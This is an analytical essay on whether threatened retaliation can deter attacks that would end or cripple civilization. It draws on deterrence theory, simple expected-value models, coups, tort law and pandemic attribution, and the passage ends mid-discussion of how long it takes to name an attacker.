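# Can retaliation deter attacks that would end or cripple civilization?

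## What deterrence is and what a threat of punishment needs

Deterrence means discouraging someone from an action by making them expect that it will not be worth it. In military affairs, the target is usually a government considering an attack, and the expectation usually rests on a threat. The U.S. Air Force's *Deterrence* (2020) repeats the American joint definition, which has two parts: a credible threat of a response that the adversary would find unacceptable, and the adversary's belief that it would lose more than it gained by acting. According to a set of lecture notes titled *Deterrence* (2025), strategists began using the word only shortly before the First World War, to describe the effect that Britain, France and Russia hoped their alliances would have on German aggression.

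Most thinking about deterrence assumes that someone will be able to retaliate after an attack. An attack that killed everyone, broke every government, or left one group in permanent control of all the others might leave no one able to do so. Whether retaliation can deter such an attack depends on what a threat of retaliation consists of and how it differs from other ways of discouraging an attacker.

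### Punishment, denial and restraint

The field's main distinction, between deterrence by punishment and deterrence by denial, comes from a Princeton monograph of January 1959 by the political scientist Glenn Snyder, who built it into a wider theory in *Deterrence and Defense* (1961). Deterrence by punishment, which some writers call cost imposition, discourages an attack by threatening to harm the attacker afterwards. Deterrence by denial discourages an attack by convincing the attacker that it will not achieve its aim. Snyder was writing about the Cold War, so for him denial meant forces that could stop an enemy from taking territory, and punishment meant nuclear weapons, but both ideas apply outside that setting.

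The threat of punishment deters a would-be burglar who stays home for fear of prison. Coleman's *Deterrence* introduces the subject with everyday cases, including one similar to this. If the burglar instead gives up on a house because the doors are steel and the safe is bolted to the floor, he is deterred by denial, which would work even in a country without police.

President Kennedy's 1961 budget message is a military example of deterrence by punishment. The U.S. Naval Institute (1964) called it one of the most authoritative statements of American policy. Kennedy wanted any potential aggressor to understand that enough American forces would survive a first strike, get through the aggressor's defenses and inflict unacceptable losses. The US National Defense Strategy of January 2026 is a current example of deterrence by denial. In it, the US promises "a strong denial defense" along the First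 Island Chain, the line of islands from Japan past Taiwan to the Philippines, to make an attack there look likely to fail (Air & Space Forces Magazine, *New Defense Strategy Prioritizes Western Hemisphere*).

Denial is easy to confuse with defense. In *Glenn Snyder's Deterrence Theory and NATO's Deterrence Strategy during the Cold War*, Yamashita quotes Snyder's distinction that deterrence works on the enemy's intentions, while defense reduces the enemy's capability to do damage. A minefield that nobody knows about is only a defense, but it also becomes a deterrent once the enemy learns of it.

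Snyder also warned that nobody can draw an absolutely sharp line between punishment and denial, and modern weapons programs still combine the two. Golden Dome, the planned U.S. missile shield, is meant to defend citizens and infrastructure against aerial attack, which is denial, and to guarantee that the United States can strike back, which is punishment. The nominee to lead U.S. Strategic Command, which runs American nuclear operations, described both purposes in his 2025 answers to the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Advance Policy Questions for Vice Admiral Richard A. Correll, USN*.

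American doctrine adds a third way to deter. Besides denying benefits and imposing costs, U.S. Strategic Command's *Deterrence Operations Joint Operating Concept* (2006) lists "encouraging restraint", which means persuading the adversary that holding back will lead to an outcome it can accept. The reasoning is that an adversary compares attacking with not attacking, so it may attack despite expecting to lose by it, if it expects to lose more by waiting. The document's example is Japan in 1941. Many senior officers knew that Japan would probably lose a war with the United States, but the leadership thought that losing raw materials and international standing would be worse.

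A second example in the same document combines all three methods. In 1991 the United States wanted to keep Saddam Hussein from using chemical weapons against the coalition that was about to drive Iraq out of Kuwait. It deployed defenses against Iraqi Scud missiles, which reduced the likely benefit of a chemical attack. President George H. W. Bush sent a letter warning that after any such attack "the American people will demand the strongest possible response", which many observers read as a nuclear threat. The coalition also made clear that it wanted only to liberate Kuwait, so Saddam could expect to keep his country if he held back.

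Iraq did not use the weapons against the coalition. It is hard to know how much any of the three measures contributed, because showing that deterrence worked means showing why something did not happen. The lecture notes in *Deterrence* compare this to dividing by zero, because almost any answer is possible. The same problem applies to the whole nuclear record, and it is worse for attacks that nobody has yet tried.

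American strategy still includes the appeal to restraint. The research firm NSI (2023) quotes the 2022 defense strategy on reducing how much competitors think they would gain, on net, from aggression "relative to restraint".

### What has to be true for punishment to deter

Denial does its work before or during an attack. Punishment comes afterwards, and so it depends on the state of the world that the attack leaves behind. For a threat of punishment to deter, five things have to hold:

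1. A retaliator (the state, force or group that would carry out the punishment) survives the attack with the means to strike.
2. The retaliator can establish who carried out the attack. Strategists call this attribution.
3. The attacker has something that the retaliator can reach and harm, such as territory, armed forces, wealth or the lives of its leaders.
4. The retaliator is willing to act when the time comes.
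5. The attacker believes all of this beforehand, and cares.

Official lists tend to be shorter. The U.S. Air Force requires capability, credibility and communication, and Yamashita gives much the same three. "Capability" then has to cover survival, attribution and the existence of a target. Grouping these together did little harm when the expected attacker was the Soviet Union, a state with a capital, an army and missiles that radar could detect, but it does more harm when the attacker could be anyone.

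Whether a threat deters an attack depends only on what the attacker believes when deciding whether to attack. A state that cannot retaliate may still deter an attack by bluffing, while a retaliatory force that the attacker has never heard of has no deterrent effect. A threat's credibility is how far the attacker believes that it can and will be carried out. Because bluffs are hard to keep up for decades against an enemy with spies, a state that wants to be believed generally has to build a force that can retaliate.

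Each requirement can fail on its own, as U.S. Strategic Command found when it compared states with non-state actors such as terrorist networks. Decision-makers in these networks often try to stay anonymous, and some networks let local cells decide when and how to attack. Their attacks can be hard to trace. They own few valuable things that an air force could hit, and there may be no channel for warning them. A group already at war with the United States may also believe that the Americans are doing everything they can to it, so that another attack would bring no further punishment.

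Of the things a threat of punishment needs, the retaliator has the least influence over whether the adversary cares about the consequences. Strategic Command points out that a cautious adversary treats even a small chance of severe harm as a strong reason to hold back, whereas a gambler discounts it. An adversary may also believe that it has so much more at stake than the retaliator, such as its regime's survival or a religious duty, that the retaliator will not follow through. Theorists write the adversary's decision as an inequality between expected losses and expected gains, but both are the adversary's own estimates.

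### How nuclear forces met these requirements

Nuclear strategists worked hardest on the problem of how a retaliator survives an attack. In *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, Wohlstetter (1959), an analyst at the RAND Corporation, wrote, "To deter an attack means being able to strike back in spite of it." Weapons that the attack would destroy don't help deter it. He argued that many commentators in the 1950s had overlooked this when they assumed that a handful of hydrogen bombs on each side made war unthinkable.

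Wohlstetter disputed a claim by the journalist Richard Rovere that aggression would still be folly even if the Soviet Union had ten thousand warheads and the United States had only ten bombs and ten old bombers. He replied that even if the ten bombers stood in strong shelters at ten different places, the chance of one of them surviving an attack of that size would be about one in a million. The United States also could not count on the bombers being in the air during an attack. Congressional testimony from 1956 put the American bomber force's average flying time at 31 hours a month, or about four percent of the time, including aircraft without bombs, though many people believed that a third of the force was aloft and ready at all times.

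A country has what strategists now call a second-strike capability if its forces can survive an attack and still strike back. Wohlstetter listed six requirements for such forces. They must run safely and affordably for years in peacetime, and they must survive the attack. Someone must then decide to retaliate and get the order through. The weapons must reach enemy territory with enough fuel to finish the mission, get past fighters and anti-aircraft missiles, and destroy their targets despite shelters and evacuation. A force that meets only five of these requirements does not deter, and an attacker may choose to strike when the force's weakest point is at its worst.

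Over the following decades, the nuclear powers solved most of these problems. They put missiles in submarines, which are hard to find, and spread their other weapons among hardened silos and bombers so that no single attack could destroy them all. Radars and satellites gave warning and usually showed where a missile had come from, although it could be unclear whose submarine had launched it. Both superpowers had cities, industry and leaders who wanted to stay in power, so each always had something the other could threaten. Speeches like Kennedy's and visible weapons convinced potential attackers that retaliation would follow.

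The weak point of a threat of punishment was the defender's willingness to carry it out. In a comparison Yamashita draws from Snyder's monograph, punishment threatens more damage than denial does, but the attacker has less reason to expect the defender to follow through. A government may well hesitate to use such powerful weapons when the other side can answer in kind. Once Soviet missiles could reach American cities, Western Europeans worried that a president might not risk New York for the sake of Hamburg. Some planners looked for ways to remove this hesitation, including dead-hand systems, which retaliate automatically or almost automatically once the leadership is gone.

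So the requirements can be met, at great expense, against a nuclear strike. Such a strike is launched from a particular place, hits targets the defender can list in advance, and does much of its damage within hours. A submarine on patrol escapes it, but that submarine, or the government that commands it, would not necessarily escape other kinds of attack.

### Kinds of attack

A civilization-ending attack causes human extinction, a collapse from which humanity never recovers, or a permanent takeover. A takeover is a seizure of power so complete that nobody else can resist or punish it. A crippling attack breaks most states' ability to function but leaves survivors who may recover.

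These outcomes differ in who is left to retaliate and whether they can. Extinction leaves no retaliator, and no attacker either, unless the attacker arranged to be spared, at least for a while. After a takeover, billions of people who want to retaliate may be alive, but by definition they cannot, even though the attacker now has more to lose than anyone in history. After a collapse, survivors may have no government, no working weapons and no way to find out who was responsible. A crippling attack might spare a submarine crew or a distant country, or leave officials who rebuild a state and still want to retaliate ten years later.

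A completed takeover therefore leaves nobody to retaliate by definition, and extinction does so almost by definition. The claim that a collapse or a crippling attack would also leave nobody to retaliate is a factual one and could easily be wrong.

No one can be sure on the day of the attack which of the two has happened. In *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg (2020) consider a disaster that destroys civilization without killing everyone at once. Humanity might never recover, or might recover in a weaker form and succumb to a later shock. They call the likelihood of such a permanent loss an open question, so an attacker who counts on collapse to escape punishment can't be sure the collapse will last.

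In the nuclear literature, "existential deterrence" refers to the existence of nuclear weapons, not to threats to the existence of humanity. McGeorge Bundy, who had been national security adviser to Presidents Kennedy and Johnson, wrote about it in "The Bishops and the Bomb", an essay in The New York Review of Books of June 1983. He meant that the mere existence of nuclear weapons deters, largely regardless of the doctrine governing their use, because no leader can be confident of how a war would go.

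### Where deterrence fits among the defenses

Deterrence is only one way to protect people from catastrophe, and it can't help with some catastrophes. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues describe three layers of defense against extinction. Prevention keeps a catastrophe from starting, response keeps it from growing to a global scale, and resilience keeps a global catastrophe from killing everyone, for instance because some people live in isolated places or have several years of stored food.

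A hazard has to get through all three layers, so the chance that it causes extinction is a product:

p = c × g × e

Here c is the chance that the catastrophe happens, g the chance that it then becomes global, and e the chance that a global catastrophe ends in extinction. With invented figures of 10%, 20% and 5%, p is 0.1%. Halving any one of the three halves p, so the best one to work on is whichever is cheapest to halve. The paper concludes that a large enough budget should usually be split across all three layers, because each gets harder to improve as spending on it grows.

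Deterrence belongs to the first layer. It can lower c only where the hazard is an agent whose choices depend on what it expects to happen. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues sort hazards by origin, and a threat of retaliation cannot prevent most of their categories, which cover natural events such as asteroid impacts, accidents, and harms that nobody foresaw. It might prevent malicious risks, in which a small group sets out to do widespread damage, and conflict risks such as wars, in which large numbers of people do harm deliberately, mostly as a means to something else.

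To the extent that response and resilience work, they work against both asteroids and attackers. They may also deter attackers, because a group that hopes to cause a global catastrophe has less reason to try if it can see that its victims would contain the damage. This is called deterrence by denial, and it is a by-product of defenses that would be worth having anyway.

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues note that the prospect of blame also gives people an incentive to avoid risky activities, so making carelessness more blameworthy should help prevent accidents. They add that the prospect of blame gives people a reason to conceal what they have done, which can make a disaster worse. A deliberate attacker has the same reason to hide, and a heavier threatened punishment makes it worth more effort to avoid getting caught.

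## The argument premise by premise

The case against relying on retaliation to prevent a civilization-ending attack fits into four lines:

1. Punishment can follow an attack only if a working retaliator is left afterwards.
2. A successful civilization-ending attack leaves no working retaliator.
3. The attacker foresees this.
4. So the threat of punishment adds nothing to the expected cost of succeeding.

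The first three lines are premises, and the fourth follows from them. The conclusion covers only the consequences the attacker would face after a successful attack. An attacker also has to consider failure, which would leave the intended victims still there and presumably wanting to retaliate. Someone could therefore accept all four lines and still believe that the threat of retaliation prevents many attacks. Whether it does depends heavily on how likely the attacker thinks failure is.

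### Which premise each objection attacks

Premise 1 applies the nuclear strategists' demand for a second-strike capability to attacks that would leave nothing behind. The main objection is that somebody could arrange the retaliation in advance. A dead-hand system might punish an attacker after everyone who built it had died, provided it still worked and could find the right target. Another objection is that an attacker may hold back for fear of blowback, the harm that an attack does to the attacker's own side without anyone retaliating. This doesn't refute premise 1, which is about punishment.

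Most of the factual disagreement is over premise 2. Takeover and extinction satisfy it more or less by definition, so the dispute is about collapse. An objector can also question what "successful" means. Many attackers would count an attack that killed a third of humanity as a success, even though it would not end civilization and would leave plenty of people able to retaliate.

Premise 3 is about what the attacker believes. Few attackers could be sure who would survive, but Wohlstetter warned against assuming that this uncertainty is enough to deter them. Some military commentators of his day had concluded that deterrence was secure simply because so much about a nuclear war was uncertain. He replied that they had confused the defender's uncertainty with the attacker's. A government's doubts about whether its own retaliatory force would survive don't by themselves make its enemy less confident,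 because the attacker picks the time and the method and can watch the defenses for weak points.

Premise 3 also fails for an attacker who never meant to end civilization, and who therefore expects a world full of potential retaliators.

Other objections concern how much the conclusion matters rather than whether the premises are true. States can punish people who attempt an attack and fail, or who are caught preparing one. If most attempts would fail, it might make little difference that nobody could punish a successful one.

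### A simple model

A small model shows how much difference it makes. It is only an illustration, with invented numbers, and it needs five quantities:

- p is the chance that the attack succeeds.
- B is what the attacker gains from success.
- C is what punishment would cost the attacker, in the same units as B.
- q is the chance that a surviving retaliator identifies and punishes the attacker.
- s is the chance that a retaliator survives a successful attack.

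All five are the attacker's own estimates. A failed attack gains nothing and always leaves a retaliator, and not attacking is worth zero.

The attacker's expected gain is pB. Punishment can come about in two ways. The attack may fail, which has a chance of 1 − p, or it may succeed and leave a retaliator anyway, which has a chance of p × s. In both cases the retaliator finds and punishes the attacker with chance q, at a cost of C. So the threat deters the attacker when

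[(1 − p) + ps]qC > pB

Suppose that success is worth 20, punishment would cost 100, and the attacker puts the chance of success at 80%.

| Chance a retaliator survives a success (s) | Chance it identifies and punishes the attacker (q) | Expected punishment | Expected gain | Attacker's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 82.8 | 16 | Holds back |
| 0 | 0.9 | 18 | 16 | Barely holds back |
| 0 | 0.3 | 6 | 16 | Attacks |

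In the first row, a successful attack gives the attacker very little protection from punishment, and the expected punishment is about five times the expected gain. The second row differs only in that no retaliator survives a successful attack. That removes more than three quarters of the expected punishment, but what remains is still slightly larger than the expected gain, so the attacker holds back. In the third row, the attacker also expects to escape punishment for most failed attacks, and so goes ahead.

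Retaliation can deter an attack even if the retaliator is not certain to survive. An attacker who is certain of success gains B and faces an expected punishment of sqC, where s is the chance that a retaliator survives, and so holds back whenever s is greater than B/(qC). The required chance of survival is 23% when q is 0.9 and more than two thirds when q is 0.3. The argument therefore needs premise 2 to be almost exactly true. Punishment can deter an attack that is certain to work if the attacker sees at least a one-in-four chance that someone capable of retaliating will be left and will know whom to blame.

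### When only failures bring punishment

If premise 2 does hold, s is zero, and the condition for deterrence becomes simpler:

(1 − p)qC > pB

Moving the terms that contain p to one side gives qC > p(B + qC), so the threat deters the attacker only while

p < qC/(B + qC)

With q at 0.9 this threshold is 90/110, or about 82%, so an attacker with an 80% chance of success only just holds back. With q at 0.3 it is 30/50, or 60%. The threshold is related to the "critical risk" in a 1959 model by Daniel Ellsberg, which Zagare and Kilgour (2000) discuss in *Perfect Deterrence*. A player's critical risk is the greatest risk of conflict the player will accept before backing down. The attacker here will accept a risk of failure of up to about 18% when punishment is likely to follow a failure, and up to 40% when it is not.

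When s is zero, the attacker can be punished only if the attack fails, and denial makes failure more likely. Suppose that better defenses cut the chance of success from 80% to 70%, with q at 0.9. The attacker's expected gain falls by 2, from 16 to 14. The expected punishment rises by 9, from 18 to 27, because the attack is more likely to leave survivors who can retaliate. More than four fifths of the benefit of better defenses therefore comes from the higher expected punishment. When a retaliator is likely to survive even a successful attack (s at 0.9), the same improvement raises the expected punishment by less than 1.

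Deterrence also depends on defense. If the defenses are so weak that p is close to 1, the expected punishment is close to zero, even if the threatened punishment is severe and investigators are good at identifying attackers.

Nakao (2019), in *Modeling Deterrence by Denial and by Punishment*, models how a defender should divide its military budget between denial, which lowers the attacker's chance of winning, and punishment, which harms the attacker whether it wins or loses. In the model, a little denial achieves almost nothing against a much stronger enemy, so a weak defender does best to spend everything on punishment. Nakao's example is North Korea, which has put its scarce resources into nuclear weapons while its conventional forces decay. A defender about as strong as the attacker should spend everything on denial, and a much stronger one should spend on both. The advice to the weak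 defender assumes that it can still punish an attacker that has won. If an attack would leave no one to retaliate, a defender too weak to make it fail would get almost nothing from either kind of spending.

In theory, a defender could make up for rare failures by threatening something worse. In *Some Thoughts on Deterrence*, a short RAND Corporation paper, Vick (1983) considers an attacker who sees a 10% chance of retaliation and would gain 20 units if none came. The threatened harm must reach 180 units, nine times the gain, before the attack stops being worthwhile. With a 1% chance of retaliation, the harm would have to reach 1,980 units.

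Vick doubts that people behave as the argument implies in the extreme case, where an infinitely bad punishment would deter at any probability above zero. In experiments, psychologists had found that most people treat a very small chance as zero, even when the outcome would be dreadful. His example is a traveler who regards his own death as infinitely bad but still flies from Los Angeles to New York. The experiments did not study people planning attacks, but if attackers think at all similarly, a defender gains little by making its threats more frightening when its enemy expects almost certain success.

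### Coups

Plotting a coup has the same structure. A government can punish plotters who fail, while plotters who succeed become the government. The economist Gordon Tullock, in *The paradox of revolution* (1971), began a line of work that treats such ventures as gambles by individuals who weigh what they would gain against what they risk. Apolte (2015), in *Gordon Tullock's Theory of Dictatorship and Revolution*, puts the theory into one formula. For a conspirator who wants a reward from the new regime, such as a post in it, the value of joining is

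(1 − π)G − πCr

Here π is the chance that the old government stays in office, G is the reward, C is the penalty, and r is a personal weight, such as the conspirator's dislike of risk. The penalty is multiplied by π because the old government can punish disloyalty only if it survives. If 1 − π is the chance of success, this is the attack model with s set to zero.

Apolte's version adds a feedback loop that the attack model lacks. When potential plotters expect more people to join, they think the government is less likely to survive and punish them, so more of them join. Past a certain point, the process sustains itself. The government could in principle stop this by raising the penalty, but may be unable to raise it enough. Recruitment for a civilization-ending attack that required many accomplices might work similarly, with undecided people joining once the attack looked likely to succeed.

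*A Public Choice Approach to Military Coups d'Etat* (Zablotsky 1992) follows Tullock in modeling an army officer's choice between supporting and opposing a coup. The officer can be punished for supporting a coup that fails, but also for opposing one that succeeds, for instance with forced early retirement. A successful coup therefore turns the power to punish against the people who might have used it on the plotters.

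Zablotsky also counted civilian demonstrations, political strikes, riots, armed attacks and assassinations in the three years before and after coups in Peru (1968), Uruguay (1973), Chile (1973) and Argentina (1976). The counts did not rise when the coups happened or in the following year, and many fell. Four coups in one region are a small sample, and Zablotsky notes that people may have stayed quiet because resisting a military ruler is dangerous rather than because they approved. Either way, millions of people survived each coup, but not many were willing to punish the new rulers.

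The comparison fails once power has been seized. Apolte quotes Tullock's remark that a dictator "lives in a state of nature", surrounded by officials who could overthrow him and might profit from doing so. A general who seizes power today may face a firing squad after the next coup, so s is low but not zero in such cases. A full takeover would have to remove that danger too.

### Defendants who cannot pay

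Accident law has a related problem. Lawyers call people judgment-proof if they cannot pay the damages a court awards. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell 1986) shows how this weakens their incentive to be careful. A person with $30,000 will treat an accident that brings $100,000 in liability like one that brings $30,000, because either would take everything. A precaution that costs $5,000 and removes a 10% chance of the larger accident is worth buying, since it prevents $10,000 of expected harm. But it saves this person only $3,000 in expected liability, so he skips it. In Shavell's model, people who are liable for any harm they cause take no care if they own little enough, and above that point they take more care the more they own.

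Limited assets can lead people and firms to engage in too much risky activity, as well as to take too little care. Shavell's other example is an electric utility with assets of $100 million that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions in losses, just because it could never lose more than it has. Shavell (2005) later restates the point for individuals, who engage in risky activities too often when their assets are smaller than the harm they might do.

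Legal scholars long failed to distinguish the judgment-proof injurer, who cannot pay, from the "disappearing defendant", whom nobody catches. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan separate the two in *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*. In the attack model, a judgment-proof attacker has a low C, and one who disappears has a low q. In a civilization-ending attack, the victims and the court disappear, a failure that accident law has never had to consider. The model represents this as a low s.

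The difference matters because it affects how punishment changes as the harm grows. For Shavell's injurer, liability rises with the harm until it equals the value of his assets, then stays constant. An attacker may face heavier retaliation for a larger attack until the attack starts destroying the forces and governments that would retaliate. Beyond that point the expected punishment falls, and if premise 2 is right, it falls to zero for the worst attacks.

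Some of Shavell's remedies carry over better than others. One is to make dangerous businesses buy liability insurance, which doesn't help if the insurer is destroyed along with everyone else. Another is to extend liability to those who control the injurer, as the law does when it holds an employer responsible for an employee. The nearest equivalent is to threaten a state that shelters or supplies an attacker, but someone must survive to carry out that threat too. Criminal penalties can punish people who have no money, but they still require police and prisons. Direct safety regulation doesn't depend on who survives, because inspectors do their work before the accident.

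### Where the model is too simple

The model allows only success and failure, but real attacks could end in many ways. Intermediate outcomes are often the worst for the attacker, since they leave victims who are badly hurt but still able to strike. Vick points out that a proper calculation would have to add up an unmanageable number of possible outcomes, but three are enough to show the effect.

The attacker in the last row of the table was not deterred, but it could be if some of its successes were only partial. Keeping q at 0.3, we can split its 80% chance of success into a 40% chance of complete success, worth 20 and leaving no retaliator, and a 40% chance of partial success, worth 10 and leaving a retaliator nine times out of ten. The expected gain falls to 12. The chance of facing a retaliator rises from 20% to 56%, so the expected punishment rises from 6 to 16.8, and the threat now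 deters. An attacker therefore needs to be confident that the damage will be complete, since a good chance of doing enormous damage is not enough.

Unfortunately, someone who has already decided to attack and fears retaliation has a reason to choose a more complete attack over a partial one.

Punishment also varies in severity. Many of Wohlstetter's contemporaries assumed that a nuclear war would mean extinction for the aggressor too. He replied that the word "extinction" needed analysis, because the Soviet Union had lost more than 20 million people in the Second World War and had recovered extremely well. The damage a crippled retaliator could still inflict might fall far short of the 100 in the example. If an attacker has nothing it minds losing, C is close to zero even when the retaliator is unharmed.

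The odds in the model are beliefs, which can be wrong. Zagare and Kilgour note that players in models of this kind may base their estimates on intelligence reports, past experience, or even prophecies and astrology. When only failed attacks are punished, a small error can determine whether the attacker goes ahead. The attacker in the second row holds back if it puts the chance of success at 80%. At 85%, its expected gain is 17 and its expected punishment is 13.5, so it attacks. If the true chance is only 20%, punishment will very probably follow, but the threat of it will have failed to deter an attack with a one-in-five chance of ending civilization. Errors in the other direction help the defender, since an attacker that underrates its own plan or overestimates the threat from survivors may hold back from an attack that would have worked.

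The model also simplifies by setting the value of not attacking at zero. An attacker may expect to lose by waiting, as Japan's leaders did in 1941. If it expects waiting to lose it 10, it will accept a gamble worth −2 on average, like the one in the second row of the table. The model also has a single attacker deciding once, so it does not cover repeated attempts by many attackers. Finally, q may differ between failed and successful attacks. Investigators whose laboratories and police forces still function should have an easier time than survivors in ruins, but they might never learn of a secret attempt that failed.

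Vick writes that the numbers in such models are arbitrary and that leaders have neither the time nor the inclination to do the calculations. That is a good reason not to read the table as an estimate of anyone's behavior. But the relation between punishment and denial doesn't depend on the particular numbers. It holds for any attacker who minds punishment, pays some attention to the odds, and believes that nobody will be left to punish a successful attack.

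Premise 3 is false for an attacker who intends only limited damage. A government might release a disease to weaken one enemy's army, or a group might sabotage one country's power supply, and the damage might then spread much further than anyone had planned. When the attacker makes the decision, it expects almost everyone to survive, so s is high. Ordinary threats of retaliation can deter such an attack, which also prevents any larger disaster it might have become. They work less well if the attacker thinks the attack is too small to provoke a response or too hard to trace. With p at 0.8, s at 0.9 and q at only 0.1, the expected punishment is 9.2 against a gain of 16, so the attacker goes ahead.

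## Pandemics and collapse: which part of the retaliator fails, and when

Premise 2 is that a successful civilization-ending attack leaves no working retaliator. To punish the attacker, a retaliator needs four things at once: working armed forces, a chain of command that can give the order, knowledge of who attacked, and a government that still sees a reason to strike. An attack can remove these at different times, so premise 2 requires only that at least one of them be missing at every moment after the attack.

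Pandemics unfold over weeks or years, which makes it hard to judge which part of a retaliator would fail and when. Gopal, Bradshaw and colleagues (2023), in *Securing Civilisation Against Catastrophic Pandemics*, describe two kinds that could bring down societies everywhere. In one, a "Wildfire" pandemic, a very contagious disease kills more than one in five of the people who fall ill. Most people can shelter at home, but some must keep supplying food, water and power and enforcing the law. If too many of these workers die, or stay away for fear of infecting their families, households run out of supplies and people go out to find more, which spreads the disease further. Fear alone could cause this, even while cases were falling.

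In a "Stealth" pandemic, the infection spreads worldwide with mild or no symptoms and causes serious harm only years later. By then, most of humanity may already be infected.

The table shows roughly when each part of the retaliator would fail. The timings are untested inferences from the two scenarios.

| | Wildfire | Stealth |
|---|---|---|
| Armed forces | Mostly intact for weeks; crews already at sea, for months | Intact for years, then ill along with everyone else |
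| Chain of command | Works at first, then weakens as services fail | Works for years |
| Attribution | Starts early, may take years | Can't start until someone notices the disease |
| Reason to act | Strong, but competes with the emergency | None before discovery, strong afterwards |

### Forces and command in a fast pandemic

The aircraft carrier USS Theodore Roosevelt docked in Guam on March 27, 2020, with Covid-19 spreading through its crew. Eventually 1,271 sailors (26.6% of the crew) tested positive, according to Johns Hopkins NCRC's *An Outbreak of Covid-19 on an Aircraft Carrier*. More than three quarters of them had no symptoms when they tested positive. Twenty-three people went to the hospital and one died. The Navy moved more than 4,000 sailors ashore and left about 800 to protect and run the ship, which sailed again after 55 days with a reduced crew of about 3,000 (*Combating an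 invisible enemy*). It resumed operations ten weeks after the outbreak sidelined it (23ABC's *USS Theodore Roosevelt returns to service after being sidelined by the coronavirus*).

A disease that killed one person in a crew of nearly 4,800 took one of the Navy's 11 active carriers out of service for most of a spring. The Navy stopped the ship to protect its sailors in peacetime, and might have kept most of them at their posts during a war. A Wildfire pandemic would leave a retaliator less choice. Even with mostly mild cases, the outbreak would quickly have exhausted the ship's own medical capacity, according to *U.S. Navy's Response to a Shipboard Coronavirus Outbreak*, and a disease that killed a fifth of its patients would do far worse.

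Nuclear retaliation doesn't depend on aircraft carriers, though. In March 2020 the head of the U.S. Navy said that ballistic missile submarine crews were being medically screened and isolated for 14 days before they deployed, and that the submarine force had had no cases (Seapower (2020)). A month later the same magazine still listed these crews' health as a special concern (Seapower). A crew already on patrol when an outbreak begins is safer still, since nobody comes aboard. Patrols last for months, so a submarine that left port shortly before a fast outbreak could miss much of it. Gopal and colleagues note that the Omicron variant of the Covid-19 virus infected about a quarter of North Americans and half of Europeans within 100 days of its first sequencing.

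The weapons would therefore probably outlast the first months of a Wildfire pandemic. The chain of command is more exposed, because a president in a bunker still depends on staff, electricity and communications. According to Gopal and colleagues, the people who repair equipment and make spare parts become essential within weeks to months, as stockpiles run down and machines break. They also expect soldiers to take over police work, which would bring much of the army into contact with the public.

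Any estimate of how fast this would happen is a guess. Gopal and colleagues say it is still an open question how likely essential workers are to risk their lives and how the death rate affects their willingness. Experience with Covid-19 doesn't answer this because it was much less deadly. Some governments might keep functioning for a long time, particularly if they had protective equipment ready for these workers.

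### Why not strike early?

A nuclear-armed government would thus have weeks, perhaps months, to retaliate, and a missile takes less than an hour to reach its target. This is a serious objection to premise 2. Engineers built second-strike forces to survive an attack that might destroy most of its targets in an afternoon, and a pandemic is much slower.

A collapsing state might also be more willing to strike than a stable one. Leaders who expect to lose most of their citizens anyway would be less afraid of enemy retaliation. An attacking government with cities of its own would have to consider what such leaders might do in the last weeks before their government stops functioning.

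But the leaders won't know in those weeks that the state is collapsing. They will hope to contain the disease, and they may need medicines, food or information from abroad. A nuclear war would end those hopes. Their reasons to wait are therefore strongest while they are most able to retaliate, and by the time they give up hope, the order may be harder to send.

Retaliators also need to know whom to strike. They could attack the most likely suspect without waiting for proof, and the prospect of this may deter a state with a known biological weapons program. But a state that expects to be blamed for any suspicious outbreak gains less by holding back. Striking on suspicion also rewards false-flag attacks, which are staged so that someone else is blamed and punished, and it does not threaten a small group whose members live in several countries.

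### How long it takes to name an attacker

U.S. policy against biological weapons relies on identifying the attacker. Bidwell and Bhatt, in *Use of Attribution and Forensic Science in Addressing Biological Weapon Threats*, call deterrence through attribution the government's primary tool. According to the Federation of American Scientists study *Microbial Forensic Science and International Relations* (2014), many countries' decisions about using force also depend on tracing a pathogen to its source, without which there would be "no basis for marshaling a response".

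Each step of an investigation can take a long time, starting with noticing that there is something to investigate. In 1984 a cult contaminated salad bars in Oregon and gave 751 people food poisoning. The trade publication DomPrep uses the case to illustrate a "silent" attack, which can take days to years to detect.

Investigators then have to decide whether the outbreak is natural. After five years, they had not produced an answer for Covid-19 that all governments accepted, although most governments wanted one and their laboratories were working. In June 2025, after more than three years of work, a panel of 27 experts judged that the weight of the evidence pointed to spillover from animals. It could not rule out a laboratory leak, and China had not shared the genetic sequences and laboratory records the panel needed (WHO (2025)). Carlson (2026), in *Animal spillover?*, reported that the argument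 flared up again in July 2026 after the release of Anthony Fauci's pandemic diaries.

It can be hard to identify the attacker even when the attack is obvious. In 2001 someone mailed letters containing anthrax to American senators and news organizations, killing five people and making 17 others ill. The FBI interviewed more than 10,000 witnesses and closed the case only in February 2010. According to *Death in the Air* (Cross 2019), an account by an FBI official, genetic work traced the spores to one flask in an Army laboratory, partly because a researcher had accidentally left some cultures to grow for too long. Several people had access to that flask, and other laboratories had received samples from it. The FBI settled on one scientist, Bruce Ivins, largely because of his behavior. He killed himself before any trial, and a review by the National Research Council concluded that the scientific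 evidence alone could not establish where the spores came from.

Investigators would be faster today. Sequencing the anthrax strain would have taken an estimated six months in 2002 and now takes weeks. Software can also guess who engineered an organism from the habits visible in its design. Alley and colleagues (2020), in *A machine learning toolkit for genetic engineering attribution to facilitate biosecurity*, built a tool that picked the right laboratory out of more than 1,000 about 70% of the time. Lewis, Jordan and colleagues (2020), in *The biosecurity benefits of genetic engineering attribution*, welcome the tool but call 70% "far from a smoking gun". Its developers had tested it on the work of scientists who were not trying to hide. The tool cannot help trace organisms that nobody engineered, and the person who designed an organism may not be the one who released it.

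An informer, an intercepted message or a boast might identify the attacker in a day. Lewis and colleagues point out, though, that better forensics won't deter people who intend to claim responsibility. But a government would want to be very sure before launching a nuclear strike. Cross expects decision-makers to set "a very high bar", and Lewis and colleagues warn of catastrophe if a state wrongly believes that another has attacked it.

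The outcome depends on a race between the investigation and the collapse. Suppose that investigators have a fixed chance each month of naming the attacker, and that the retaliator has a fixed chance each month of ceasing to function. If attribution takes A months on average and the retaliator lasts R months on average, the chance that attribution comes first is

R/(A + R)

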